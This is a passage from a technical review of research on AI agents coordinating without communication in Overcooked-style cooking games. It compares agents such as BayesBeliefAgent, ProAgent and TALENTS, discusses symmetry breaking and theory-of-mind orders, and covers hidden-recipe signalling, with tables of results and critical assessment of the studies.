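Goel and colleagues used the Open, Ring and Forced Coordination layouts. The partners were 12 agents trained by reinforcement learning, with extra rewards that gave them preferences. Partners in the logistics group differed over plating and washing, those in the cooking group over chopping and boiling rice, and those in the sourcing group over fetching mushrooms and rice. In the logistics group, each of the two jobs carried either a bonus of 20 or a penalty of 30, and each of the four partners had a different combination.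 Each tested agent played every partner with five random seeds. The main language model was GPT-4o, and the tests were repeated with the newer GPT-5.2.

### The belief-action gap

To separate knowing from acting, they introduced the belief-action gap, the share of decisions at which the agent has correctly identified the partner's skill but starts or continues a skill that doesn't complement it. In the abstract, this is a share of all decisions, while in the main text it is a share of only those where the estimate was correct or sufficiently confident. Each cell below gives the value for BayesBeliefAgent and then for ProAgent, averaged over the three groups of partners.

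| Measure | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's skill identified correctly | 0.79, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.61, 0.60 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.20, 0.41 | 0.28, 0.38 | 0.42, 0.47 |
| Complementary skill within three steps of a contradiction | 0.66, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.26 |
| Same skill as the partner | 0.15, 0.30 | 0.23, 0.30 | 0.37, 0.41 |

The two agents identify the partner's skill equally well, but in Open the gap is half as large for BayesBeliefAgent. The agent seems to improve by acting on its beliefs sooner rather than by having better ones. The accuracy figures cover only identifying what the partner is doing now, which is easier than predicting what it will do next.

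The figures labelled "ProAgent" may well belong to a version of BayesBeliefAgent that has the same beliefs and prompt but never interrupts a skill. Goel and colleagues also tested this version, and the differences they report between it and the full agent match the differences in the belief-action gap between "ProAgent" and BayesBeliefAgent to two decimals in all seven settings. The caption of their detailed breakdown also names the version without interruption. This would explain the equal accuracy, since both agents would be running the same tracking code. It would also make the comparison a cleaner test of interruption, but it would no longer be a comparison with ProAgent.

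A more serious problem with the measure is that it uses a fixed table, which Goel and colleagues wrote before the tests, to decide which roles complement each other, whatever the state of the kitchen. In the table, serving complements only assembly, so if an agent delivers a finished burrito while its partner is washing plates, the delivery counts as a failure to act on the agent's belief. Passing items on complements no role, even in Forced Coordination, where the cooks depend on it. A very good agent would therefore still have a sizeable gap between belief and action. Both agents are scored with the same table, so comparing them is more informative than looking at either number alone.

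### What interrupting adds to the score

Another comparison uses three simpler rules for interrupting. The first interrupts every ten steps, the second interrupts whenever the partner finishes a skill or is holding something relevant to the task, and the third uses a separate language model to decide whether to replan. All three use the same belief prompt as BayesBeliefAgent. The table gives average scores, with interruptions per episode in brackets, and includes the version that never interrupts and one with no beliefs.

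| Layout and partners | BayesBeliefAgent | Never interrupts | No beliefs | Every ten steps | Partner events | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, logistics | 1533 (2) | 1190 | 1080 | 1490 (43) | 1510 (169) | 1480 (119) |
| Open, cooking | 337 (2) | 263 | 274 | 515 (15) | 304 (50) | 403 (34) |
| Open, sourcing | 1420 (3) | 1110 | 1015 | 1395 (51) | 1370 (115) | 1400 (98) |
| Ring, logistics | 663 (2) | 566 | 212 | 695 (67) | 629 (107) | 721 (97) |
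| Ring, cooking | 231 (8) | 264 | 215 | 218 (76) | 202 (88) | 201 (111) |
| Ring, sourcing | 506 (9) | 439 | 607 | 416 (53) | 455 (111) | 558 (103) |

In Open with the logistics and sourcing groups, all the rules for interrupting score about equally well, and each beats never interrupting by roughly 300 points. These are the only two settings where the full BayesBeliefAgent's lead over the version that never interrupts is statistically clear (343 points, with a 95% interval from 75 to 601, and 310 points, from 42 to 566). This is decent evidence that interrupting helps in some kitchens, but there is little evidence that using contradictions to decide when to interrupt raises the score more than the other rules do. At least one simpler rule scored higher in three of the six settings, and interrupting every ten steps beat BayesBeliefAgent by 178 points in Open with the cooking group.

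The agent with no beliefs had the highest average score, 607, in Ring with the sourcing group. Its standard deviation was almost as large, at 582, so a few very good episodes could account for the high average.

BayesBeliefAgent's clear advantage is that it rarely interrupts its current skill. This saves less computation than a reader might expect from the figures in brackets, because the language model also has to choose a new skill whenever the old one ends. Skills are normally limited to 30 steps, so an episode needs at least 80 calls whatever rule the agent uses for interrupting. An agent that changes plan less often should also be easier for its partner to understand. But the partners here are trained agents that probably pay little attention to the agent's plans, so the tests may understate the harm of constantly changing them.

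In Open with the logistics group, the score rises by 29% and the belief-action gap falls from 0.43 to 0.17, but it is hard to see how two interruptions could do this. Each one brings the next decision forward by at most 30 steps or so, for a total of about 60 steps out of 2400. With a stricter threshold for contradictions, the agent interrupted itself 0.8 times per episode and still scored 1450. An interruption could have lasting effects if it breaks up a bad pattern between the cooks, but Goel and colleagues don't show this happening.

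In the Open kitchen with the logistics group, the researchers varied the contradiction threshold, the required confidence, the length of the pause and the scale of the likelihoods, one at a time. The default was best every time. The alternatives all scored between 1450 and 1495, a small drop compared with the standard deviation of 410. The researchers don't describe choosing the defaults on separate data, so a small part of the main result may be due to tuning.

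### Compared with other agents

The next table compares BayesBeliefAgent with ProAgent and with GAMMA and TALENTS, two agents trained for this game by reinforcement learning. Scores are averages, with standard deviations.

| Layout and partners | BayesBeliefAgent, GPT-4o | BayesBeliefAgent, GPT-5.2 | ProAgent | Better of GAMMA and TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, logistics | 1533 ± 410 | 1485 ± 340 | 732 ± 310 | 1212 ± 193 |
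| Open, cooking | 337 ± 270 | 395 ± 234 | 388 ± 253 | 398 ± 158 |
| Open, sourcing | 1420 ± 390 | 1360 ± 306 | 549 ± 327 | 1101 ± 321 |
| Ring, logistics | 663 ± 468 | 705 ± 302 | 313 ± 252 | 1124 ± 225 |
| Ring, cooking | 231 ± 232 | 285 ± 114 | 161 ± 143 | 935 ± 298 |
| Ring, sourcing | 506 ± 161 | 470 ± 173 | 271 ± 234 | 1237 ± 308 |
| Forced Coordination, logistics | 14 ± 21 | 0 | 0 | 53 ± 91 |
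| Forced Coordination, cooking | 9 ± 16 | 9 ± 16 | 0 | 64 ± 111 |
| Forced Coordination, sourcing | 18 ± 25 | 45 ± 40 | 9 ± 15 | 54 ± 77 |

In Open, BayesBeliefAgent scored more than twice as much as ProAgent with the logistics and sourcing groups, and these leads are large compared with the noise. With the cooking group, the GPT-4o version scored less than both ProAgent and Hypothetical Minds (369), although Goel and colleagues state that their agent outperforms all the others based on language models.

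Tracking the partner explains only part of BayesBeliefAgent's lead over ProAgent. Without any beliefs, BayesBeliefAgent is a plain planner with a slightly different setup, and it still scored 1080 in Open with the logistics group, compared with ProAgent's 732. So 348 points of the full agent's 801-point lead have nothing to do with beliefs or interruptions. With the sourcing group, the same is true of 466 points out of 871.

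The lead over ProAgent in Open also depends on the partners. In a separate test, Goel and colleagues paired each agent with BayesBeliefAgent, ProAgent, GAMMA and TALENTS in turn. In Open, BayesBeliefAgent averaged 1067 and ProAgent 1044, a negligible difference. In Ring, BayesBeliefAgent still led by 1034 to 399.

GAMMA or TALENTS was ahead in seven of the nine settings, often by a wide margin. Goel and colleagues conclude that the language model's planning is the main bottleneck. If so, GPT-5.2 didn't remove the bottleneck, since it did better than GPT-4o in three of the six Open and Ring settings and worse in the other three.

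In the Forced Coordination kitchen, all the agents score very little, so a difference of a few points isn't meaningful. BayesBeliefAgent interrupts itself less than once per episode. It identifies its partner's skill less often there, which may leave it too unsure to interrupt. But agents using the simpler rules interrupted themselves up to 96 times per episode and also scored no more than 19 points.

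### What people had to write by hand

Goel and colleagues wrote BayesBeliefAgent's skills by hand, grouped them into roles, decided which roles go together, and supplied a controller to carry out the skills. Like ProAgent's list, their skill list has no entry for a partner stepping aside to make room. Someone would have to write all of this again for a new game. Goel and colleagues regard the fixed, coarse list of skills as a key limitation and suggest having the agent learn its skills instead.

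They also leave open whether the agent can cope with a partner that changes its strategy. The partners in their tests move from job to job but keep the same preferences throughout. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which introduced TALENTS, tested this by swapping the partner for one with different preferences after 1200 steps. At each step, TALENTS moves a little probability back to every type of partner so that it can revise its estimate. A version without that feature kept its old estimate after the swap and scored less in the second half.

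BayesBeliefAgent's prior has no such feature, and its counts of finished skills never fade. After 60 plate jobs and no rice jobs, it would start each new job with odds of 61 to 1 for plates over rice. In the earlier example, a single step towards the rice shifts the odds by a factor of about 27, so two such steps would make rice the more likely job. The agent might therefore adapt quickly to a partner that walks the way its own controller does, but it would take longer with one that moves less predictably.

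## Deciding who gives way

An agent that adapts to its partner can still fail if the partner is adapting to it at the same time. Two people who meet in a narrow hallway often step to the same side, and then both step back to the other. Agents in cooking tasks have this problem when they need the same square, pot or plate, and without messages neither can offer to let the other go first.

### Where cooks clash

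*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) explains that if both players try to enter the same square at the same time step, neither moves. *OvercookedV2* (2025), a later version of the game, also returns colliding players to where they stood. Both cooks therefore lose a step and stay in the same positions, so they collide again if they repeat their choices.

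In *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for trained agents, one agent sometimes stands on a square that the other needs and doesn't step aside, and both stay there until one happens to act at random or the episode ends. In other episodes, both agents go to the same pot when they could have split the work. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) includes a kitchen called Bottleneck, where the cooks often have to use a corridor that fits only one at a time.

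The agent and its partner can also get stuck waiting for each other at a piece of equipment. For example, the agent may stand below the pot with the next onion, waiting for the pot to be free, while the partner stands behind the agent with a plate. The partner can't empty the pot until the agent moves.

Duplicated work takes longer to notice because the cooks may never get in each other's way. If both set off for a plate when there is only one soup, one of them makes a wasted trip. Goel and colleagues' agents chose the same skill as their partner in 15 to 41% of decisions.

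### How good reasoning keeps them stuck

Suppose two copies of a model stand on either side of the square below the pot, each with an onion. Each expects the other to move in, so both wait. On the next turn, each expects the other to wait again, so both move in and collide. Each prediction was reasonable given what the partner had just done, but it failed because the partner was reasoning in the same way.

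More reasoning doesn't help two agents decide who gives way if both reason in the same way. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) uses the term symmetry breaking for the ability of identical agents to act differently when their observations are equivalent. Without randomness, such agents provably can't get the best payoff in a game that requires them to choose differently.

A little randomness is enough to settle who takes a square. If each cook steps forward with probability $p$ and otherwise waits, exactly one of them steps forward with probability

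$$2p(1-p),$$

which is at most 1/2. At $p = 1/2$ they waste one step on average, and the chance that they are still stuck after five steps is 1 in 32. Choosing at random who fetches a plate is more expensive, because a wrong choice can cost a whole trip.

### What the controller can fix

Carroll and colleagues found that their models of human play sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other, so they added a rule that made a stuck model take a random action. They also found that a planning agent with an inaccurate model of its partner could do very badly because the two got stuck. The human models in that test were deterministic, so if a wrong prediction led to a step that changed nothing, the planner would probably make the same prediction again.

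ProAgent's controller has two remedies of this kind. It searches for another route, and it moves randomly when the agent has no clear goal. Both take little computation and don't require predicting what the partner intends.

A blocked cook can take another route only if the layout has one. In Cramped Room, a cook with an onion has to wait until the one square below the pot is free. In Coordination Ring, a cook can go round the loop the other way, but if its partner does the same, they meet again on the far side.

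The random moves have a different limitation. Under the rule as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the controller wouldn't start moving at random just because the partner was in the way, since an agent trying to put an onion in the pot still has a clear goal.

Neither remedy prevents duplicated work. A controller that receives the skill "pick up a plate" finds the shortest free path to the plates without checking whether the partner is going there too. Only the part of the agent that chooses skills can decide to leave the plate to the partner.

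### Orders of theory of mind

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, argue that many of these clashes come from a mismatch in how deeply the two agents reason about each other. They call this depth theory-of-mind order, the number of levels of "the partner thinks that I think" in an agent's reasoning.

An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings. An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is an order-0 agent, predicts what it will do, and chooses the best response. An order-2 agent assumes that its partner is an order-1 agent. For agent $i$ with partner $j$,

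$$\pi_i^{(0)}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\, Q(s, a),$$

$$\pi_i^{(1)}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\, Q\big(s,\, a,\, \pi_j^{(0)}(s)\big),$$

$$\pi_i^{(2)}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\, Q\big(s,\, a,\, \pi_j^{(1)}(s)\big).$$

Here $Q$ is the expected future reward. The last term in the brackets of the second and third formulas is the action the agent expects from its partner. Mu and colleagues stop at order 2 because studies suggest that people rarely go further.

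The formulas describe ideal agents, but in the experiments a language model replaces the calculation of $Q$. For an order-2 agent, the model predicts what the agent would do at order 0 and how an order-1 partner would respond, then decides what the agent should do given that response.

The simplest test is a game with two options, A and B. Both players score 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. In one version, each player sees only what its partner chose in the previous round. Suppose both have just chosen A:

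| Order | What the agent expects its partner to do | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing new, so it takes the partner's A as given | B |
| 1 | Switch to B, as an order-0 partner would | A |
| 2 | Stay with A, as an order-1 partner would | B |

Two order-0 agents both switch to B, score nothing, and both switch back. Two order-1 agents both stay with A, each waiting for the other to switch. But an order-0 agent and an order-1 agent immediately choose differently, and keep doing so because neither has a reason to change.

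Two order-1 agents reasoning as above stay stuck and score zero over 15 rounds, while two players choosing at random would average 37.5 points out of 75.

### Fixed orders in a symmetric kitchen

Mu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.3-70B, running each pair 30 times. Besides the two-option game, they used grids where two agents had to reach separate goals without colliding or swapping places. In the harder grid, one agent had to move away from its own goal to let the other through.

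The kitchen was a version of Cramped Room with one pot, one serving point, two onion dispensers and two plate dispensers, all laid out symmetrically. Each pair had 100 time steps to finish the task, and a failure counted as 100 steps. Where the table has two figures, there is one for each way of assigning the two agents to positions.

| Orders | Two-option game, points out of 75 | Harder grid, steps (limit 30) | Kitchen, steps (limit 100) |
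|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 30.0 and 29.9 | 95.0 and 99.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 and 75 | 8.1 and 7.1 | 44.2 and 43.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 and 75 | 7.1 and 7.9 | 48.9 and 51.0 |

In the kitchen, pairs one order apart finished in 44 to 51 steps, while the other pairs took 84 to 100. Pairs of order-0 agents failed in all 30 runs. Most changes to an agent's design in earlier experiments made a much smaller difference, and here the model and the kitchen stayed the same.

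The table also shows that the best order of theory of mind for an agent depends on its partner, so a higher order isn't always better. An order-1 agent does well with an order-0 partner but almost always fails with a copy of itself.

### Estimating the partner's order

Since an agent doesn't know its partner's order in advance, Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that estimates it during play. At each step, the agent predicts what three hypothetical partners, one of each order, would do. It picks one of these predictions to respond to, favoring hypothetical partners that have been right more often. After seeing what the real partner does, it updates each hypothetical partner's record.

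They tried two standard rules for choosing whom to believe. Follow-the-Leader counts each hypothetical partner's mistakes and always uses the one with the fewest. Hedge gives each one a weight, which starts at 1, and chooses among them at random in proportion to their weights. After each step it updates the weights by

$$w^{(k)} \leftarrow w^{(k)}\, e^{-\eta\, \ell^{(k)}},$$

where $\ell^{(k)}$ is 1 if the order-$k$ prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. The learning rate $\eta$, set to 1 here, controls how heavily a mistake counts.

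Suppose orders 0 and 2 predict the partner's action correctly and order 1 does not. The weights become 1, $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and 1. Dividing by their total of 2.37 gives probabilities of about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. A second wrong prediction from order 1 alone would lower its probability to about 0.06.

Mu and colleagues describe two kitchen episodes with the Hedge agent, one with an order-0 partner and one with an order-1 partner. Up to step 4, the cooks' actions don't need coordinating, so the agent learns nothing about its partner's order. At step 5, both cooks want to approach the pot. The order-0 partner steps forward, and the two clash over the same square. The order-1 partner expects the agent to move into that square, so it stays where it is.

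This is the first evidence that distinguishes the hypothetical partners. At step 6, the agent paired with the order-0 partner gives way, while the agent paired with the order-1 partner gets ready to put its onion in the pot. So the agent learns which partner it has from the first conflict, losing about one step.

With partners of fixed order, the adaptive agent finished the kitchen task in 44 to 58 steps on average, about as fast as the well-matched pairs. In the two-option game, the Follow-the-Leader version scored 75 with partners of orders 0 and 2, and 70 with an order-1 partner. The five-point difference is one lost round, as expected if the agent starts by assuming its partner is order 0 and corrects itself after a single failure.

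### Two agents that both adapt

Two adaptive agents using Follow-the-Leader scored 0 in the two-option game. The table shows how this can happen, assuming both have just chosen A and each breaks ties in favour of the lowest order.

| Round | Order each agent assumes | What each expects its partner to choose | What both choose | Mistakes so far by orders 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | B | A | 1, 0, 1 |
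| 2 | 1 | A | B | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | 2, 1, 2 |
| 4 | 1 | B | A | 2, 2, 2 |

After each round, both agents correctly adjust to what the other just did, but because both change at once, neither adjustment fits the next round. This is the hallway problem again, except that the agents now fail to coordinate on the order in which they act rather than on which action to take.

Two Hedge agents averaged 68 points. Each agent randomly draws the order of the hypothetical partner whose prediction it will use, so the two can draw different orders. The weights start equal, which gives each agent a two-thirds chance of drawing an order that leads it to choose A and a one-third chance of drawing one that leads to B. The agents therefore choose differently in the first round with probability $2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{4}{9}$. Once they do, all three hypothetical partners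 predict that the real partner will stay with its choice, and the pair keeps scoring.

So Hedge's advantage in self-play comes mainly from randomness, which Carroll and colleagues also added to their human models when the models got stuck. In the kitchen, Hedge made little difference: two Hedge agents took 50.5 steps and two Follow-the-Leader agents took 51.2. This is probably because the language model's choices vary more there and break the symmetry anyway.

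### How much the orders explain

In the two-option game, order-0 and order-2 agents always choose the same option, since each added level of reasoning reverses the choice. Mu and colleagues propose that agents coordinate well if they are one order apart. But with only orders 0, 1 and 2, the results fit equally well with the explanation that odd-order agents coordinate well with even-order ones. Pairing an order-3 agent with an order-0 agent could distinguish the two explanations, since their orders are three apart but one is odd and the other even.

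An even simpler explanation could be that the adaptive agent learns whether its partner tends to yield, which doesn't require any nested beliefs. In the conflict over the pot, the order-0 partner pushed ahead and the order-1 partner gave way. Mu and colleagues didn't compare the adaptive agent with one that just counts how often its partner has yielded. If that agent did as well, the three hypothetical partners would be a needlessly complicated way to get the same information.

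The experiment used a symmetric kitchen to make coordination harder. In an ordinary kitchen, both cooks can usually see that one of them is nearer the pot or already carrying the right item. The experiment used one model at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its choices almost deterministic, and every run used the same random seed. The 30 runs therefore show that the result is repeatable in this kitchen, but they provide little evidence about other kitchens.

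The effect weakened when Mu and colleagues added a third option to the game and raised the temperature to 0.9. Players still had to choose differently from each other, but two of the three options would work. In the version where agents see only the last choice, well-matched pairs scored 47 to 74 and the others 41 to 66. An order-1 agent in the first seat with an order-2 partner scored 46.5, below the 50 that random choices would earn. Since the number of options and the temperature changed together, it isn't clear which mattered more.

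The adaptive agent was also paired with two partners that don't use language models, a greedy planner and an agent from population-based training. It usually classified both as order 0. A fixed order-1 agent would suit such partners, so adapting helps less with them. It is most useful when the partner may also be reasoning about the agent. Across different partners in the kitchen, the adaptive agent averaged 48 to 49 steps, the fixed order-1 agent 56, and the agent from population-based training 49.

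### Copies of one model at a shared resource

Many multi-agent systems run several copies of one language model, which makes symmetric conflicts more likely. Yuan, Fang and colleagues built a test called DivvyBench to isolate the problem (*Theory of Scene*, 2026). Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B see eight targets and have ten steps to collect them all. They choose at the same time and can't communicate. In one setting, a target counts only if exactly one agent picks it, as with a plate that only one cook should fetch. In the other, both agents have to pick it together.

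When the agents simply chose the most useful action, they collected everything in 41% of episodes where they had to split up and 97% of those where they had to meet. Asking them to predict each other first raised the rate to 73% when they had to split up but lowered it to 87% when they had to meet.

The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the agents had to meet, but only about 30% of the time when they had to split up. Seeing the partner's earlier choices didn't make predictions more accurate when the agents had to split up. This was when they most needed the predictions, and even poor ones helped them separate.

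Yuan and colleagues also work out how far randomness can go. If two identical agents draw from the same probabilities over $K$ targets, they pick different ones with probability at most $1 - 1/K$. To collect eight targets in the minimum of four steps, they would need to succeed with 8, 6, 4 and then 2 targets left. The chance of that is at most

$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{5}{6} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.27.$$

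The Theory of Scene method prompts each agent to plan for the whole team instead of predicting what its partner will do. Each agent works out whether the targets require the team to split up or meet, divides the work, and takes the part that matches its own label, such as "Leader" or "Follower". With these labels and a temperature of 0, the method succeeded in every episode. When the agents had identical descriptions, it succeeded in 0.7% of the episodes where they had to split up, but just naming them "A0" and "A1" raised that to 92.7%.

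Other differences between the agents can also break the symmetry, but they may do harm when the agents need to meet. When Yuan and colleagues reversed the order in which one agent saw the targets, the agents that simply chose the most useful action split up successfully in 95% of episodes but never met. Cooks need to do both, because they should fetch different items but, in Forced Coordination, have to use the same counter for a handover.

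Yuan and colleagues then tested their method, Theory of Scene, in a cooking game with shared, single-use stations and no messages. Agents using it delivered 3.7 dishes per episode, compared with 3.1 for prompts based on ProAgent and on Hypothetical Minds, and 2.4 for baseline agents that neither predicted their partner's actions nor divided the work. The ratio of dishes delivered to this baseline, averaged across difficulty levels, was 1.67 for Theory of Scene and 1.41 for a basic theory-of-mind prompt. Adding Theory of Scene's instructions about roles and tasks to the theory-of-mind prompt raised its ratio to 1.66. The benefit in this game therefore seems to come from thinking about how to divide the work, and predicting the partner as well did no harm.

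The same conflict appears in the dining philosophers problem, a standard puzzle in computer science. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, they deadlock and nobody can eat. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) had language models play the philosophers, acting simultaneously and without messages. The share of episodes with a deadlock ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for random actions. GPT-5.2 still served more meals than the random agents (0.45 per time step, compared with 0.30), so the deadlock rate alone can understate a model's performance.

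A paragraph in the prompt made a large difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Added instruction | Episodes with a deadlock | Meals per time step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Think about what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Sometimes wait a turn or two at random | 0% | 0.28 |
| Even-numbered seats take the right fork first, odd-numbered seats the left | 0% | 0.73 |

Each added instruction was tested in only 20 episodes, so the differences between 0% and 5% mean little. The number of meals completed is more informative. Random waiting prevents deadlock but wastes time, whereas the seat rule settles who goes first without any waiting.

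Agents that yield too readily can do as badly as agents that yield too little. When the dining philosophers took turns, so that two could never grab at once, Claude Opus 4.5 still got stuck in 60% of episodes. In those episodes, it spent about 36% of its actions waiting.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that it was playing single-round games with a copy of itself. Games that reward the players for choosing differently were the hardest, and several small open models came close to the worst possible result in them. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark for independent random play in nearly all the games. It isn't clear how they did this in games where the copies had to differ. Sinishaw and colleagues ran the copies as Players 1 and 2 but write that the agents had no player index to break the tie.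 If the models could see their number, they may have used it the way Yuan and colleagues' agents used their labels.

Knowing that its partner is a copy doesn't give an agent a way to tell the two apart, and it can make coordination worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks that include a signalling game and a narrow tunnel where one agent has to go first. In the signalling game, telling models that their partner was a copy lowered their coordination. The models behaved as if a copy would settle on the same arbitrary convention, but their own choices weren't consistent enough for that.

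Using a label or seat number to decide who gives way works well when one designer writes the prompts for both agents. An agent with an unfamiliar partner can still identify which of them is "Player 1", but the partner may not follow a rule that Player 1 goes first. Neither has evidence of which rule the other is using until one of them yields or pushes ahead.

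## When an action has to carry information

Two cooks who want the same square can both see the whole kitchen, so each is unsure only of what the other intends to do. If only one of them can see the recipe, the other is also missing a fact about the kitchen, and without messages it can learn that fact only from what its partner does.

*OvercookedV2* creates this problem by hiding the recipe and limiting how far the cooks can see. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues built it because their experiments suggested that the original kitchens were a weak test of coordination with strangers.

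### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions

Gessler and colleagues argue that much of the drop in self-play agents' scores with strangers occurs because strangers leave the kitchen in states that the agents never saw in training. They consider this a simpler cause than conventions, the usual explanation. When they played with the agents in Carroll and colleagues' online demonstration, they found that leaving plates on several counters in Cramped Room could stop the agents from making progress. Some stood in a corner, while others kept putting down and picking up the same onion.

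The test compared ten agents trained by ordinary self-play with ten trained by self-play that began each episode from a randomly chosen state saved from games between different agents. No agent trained with another agent as its partner. The table gives average scores.

| Layout | Ordinary training, own partner | Ordinary training, strangers | Varied starts, own partner | Varied starts, strangers |
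|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The first two kitchens had almost no gap to close. Varied starts nearly removed the gap in Forced Coordination and more than doubled the score with strangers in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. This is good evidence that conventions caused less of the gap than people had assumed. But agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit still scored about a quarter lower with strangers, so the claim that unfamiliar states cause most of the gap is better supported in Forced Coordination than in those two kitchens. The shared pool of saved states may also have encouraged the agents to form similar habits.

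Gessler and colleagues attribute the result to how much the cooks can see. If both see everything, each can work out a good joint plan from the current state alone, and they fail only if they pick plans that clash immediately. Most of the original kitchens have few good plans to choose from.

A toy task called the Button Game illustrates the difference. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two bulbs, one that lights for a cat and one for a dog. Bob sees which bulb lights up and guesses the animal. He can always guess correctly, whichever button Alice presses, so the two don't need a convention. Ten pairs trained through self-play still failed when they swapped partners, because each Bob had learned only about his own Alice's favourite buttons. A Bob that trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with all ten Alices.

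A language model that does better with new partners than a self-play agent does may simply be coping better with unfamiliar situations, because it hasn't learned the game from a narrow set of kitchen states.

### Hiding the recipe

In the new experiments, each cook sees only two squares in every direction. The soup takes three of one ingredient or three of another, and a block called the recipe indicator shows which. After each delivery the game picks a new recipe at random. Delivering the right soup earns 20 points, and delivering the wrong one loses 20. Without the penalty, a cook that couldn't see the recipe could ignore its partner and make the two soups in turn.

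Suppose the recipe is onion or broccoli, and only the agent's partner can see which. Depending on the layout, the partner has up to three ways to pass this on:

- It can press a button that displays the recipe for a while, at a cost in points. The display is correct whatever the partner intended.
- It can put an onion in the pot. This makes progress on an onion soup and spoils a broccoli soup, so a competent partner would do it only if the recipe was onion.
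- It can put an onion on a counter where the agent will see it. This does nothing towards either soup, so its meaning depends on a convention.

Gessler and colleagues call a signal like the button "grounded" and a signal like the counter "arbitrary". The pot falls in between, because the agent has to assume that its partner is trying to make the right soup.

The same Bayesian calculation that infers a partner's subtask also shows why the pot and the counter differ. Say the partner would put an onion in the pot with probability 0.9 if the recipe was onion and 0.05 if it was broccoli. From even odds, seeing it do so gives

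$$P(\text{onion soup}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.95.$$

For the counter, suppose half of all possible partners use an onion to mean onion soup and half use it to mean broccoli. The action is then equally likely under both recipes, and the agent's belief stays at 0.5.

### Scores with a hidden recipe

Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of layout, each in a simple and a larger version. Grounded Coordination includes the button that carries a penalty. Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, but the cooks find out when a delivery was correct, so they can try out a code and keep it if it works. Demo Cook has neither, so the uninformed cook has to learn the recipe from what its partner puts in the pot.

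The experiment tested four training methods: ordinary self-play, self-play with varied starts, Other-Play, and Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). Other-Play here shuffles the identities of the ingredients separately for each agent during training, so that a code tied to a particular ingredient stops working. The first column of scores is for self-play agents with their own partners, and the rest are for agents with strangers trained by the same method.

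| Layout | Self-play, own partner | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-Play | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | about 180 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

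With their own partners, self-play agents earn as many points as seven to ten soups would bring. With strangers, they lose points in four of the six layouts, often because they keep delivering the wrong soup. Recordings show that they had learned codes, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, and that a stranger misread the code or stopped moving. The agents in Grounded Coordination could have pressed the button and taken the penalty, but they had learned in self-play to avoid it.

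Varied starts help much less here than in the original kitchens. The exception is the simple Demo Cook layout, where the score with strangers rises from 36 to 112. Demo Cook is also the only kind of layout where all four methods score above zero. This would make sense if strangers can interpret an onion in the pot more easily than one on the counter. But scores vary widely between pairings, with standard deviations of up to 124 points, and the layouts also differ in other ways.

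All these agents used reinforcement learning. Hayler and colleagues studied how language models handle the same problem, using much smaller text games that don't involve cooking. They chose small games partly because agents like ProAgent depend on hand-built prompts and controllers, which the developer of an unfamiliar partner is unlikely to share. It is also hard to tell why a team failed in a complex game. They name Overcooked as a setting for future work.

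### Cat and Dog

In the simplest of these games, a wall separates Alice and Bob, and Alice sees whether a cat or a dog is on her side. She acts once, then Bob does.

| Player | Choice | Points for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | End the game | 1 |
| Alice | Remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
| Alice | Turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave it off | 0 |
| Bob | Guess correctly | 10 |
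| Bob | Guess wrongly | −10 |
| Bob | Decline to guess | 0.5 |

If both players take "light on" to mean cat and "light off" to mean dog, they earn 10 points every time. They also earn 10 if both use the opposite convention, and the rules give no reason to prefer either one.

Let $q$ be the probability that Bob reads the light the way Alice meant it. If she uses the light and he guesses, the team can expect

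$$10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$$

points. Removing the wall always earns $10 - 5 = 5$, so the light is the better choice only if $q$ is above 0.75. With a stranger, $q$ should be about 0.5 and the light is worth nothing on average, which is less than Alice would get by ending the game. Bob should decline to guess unless he is at least 52.5% sure of what the light means.

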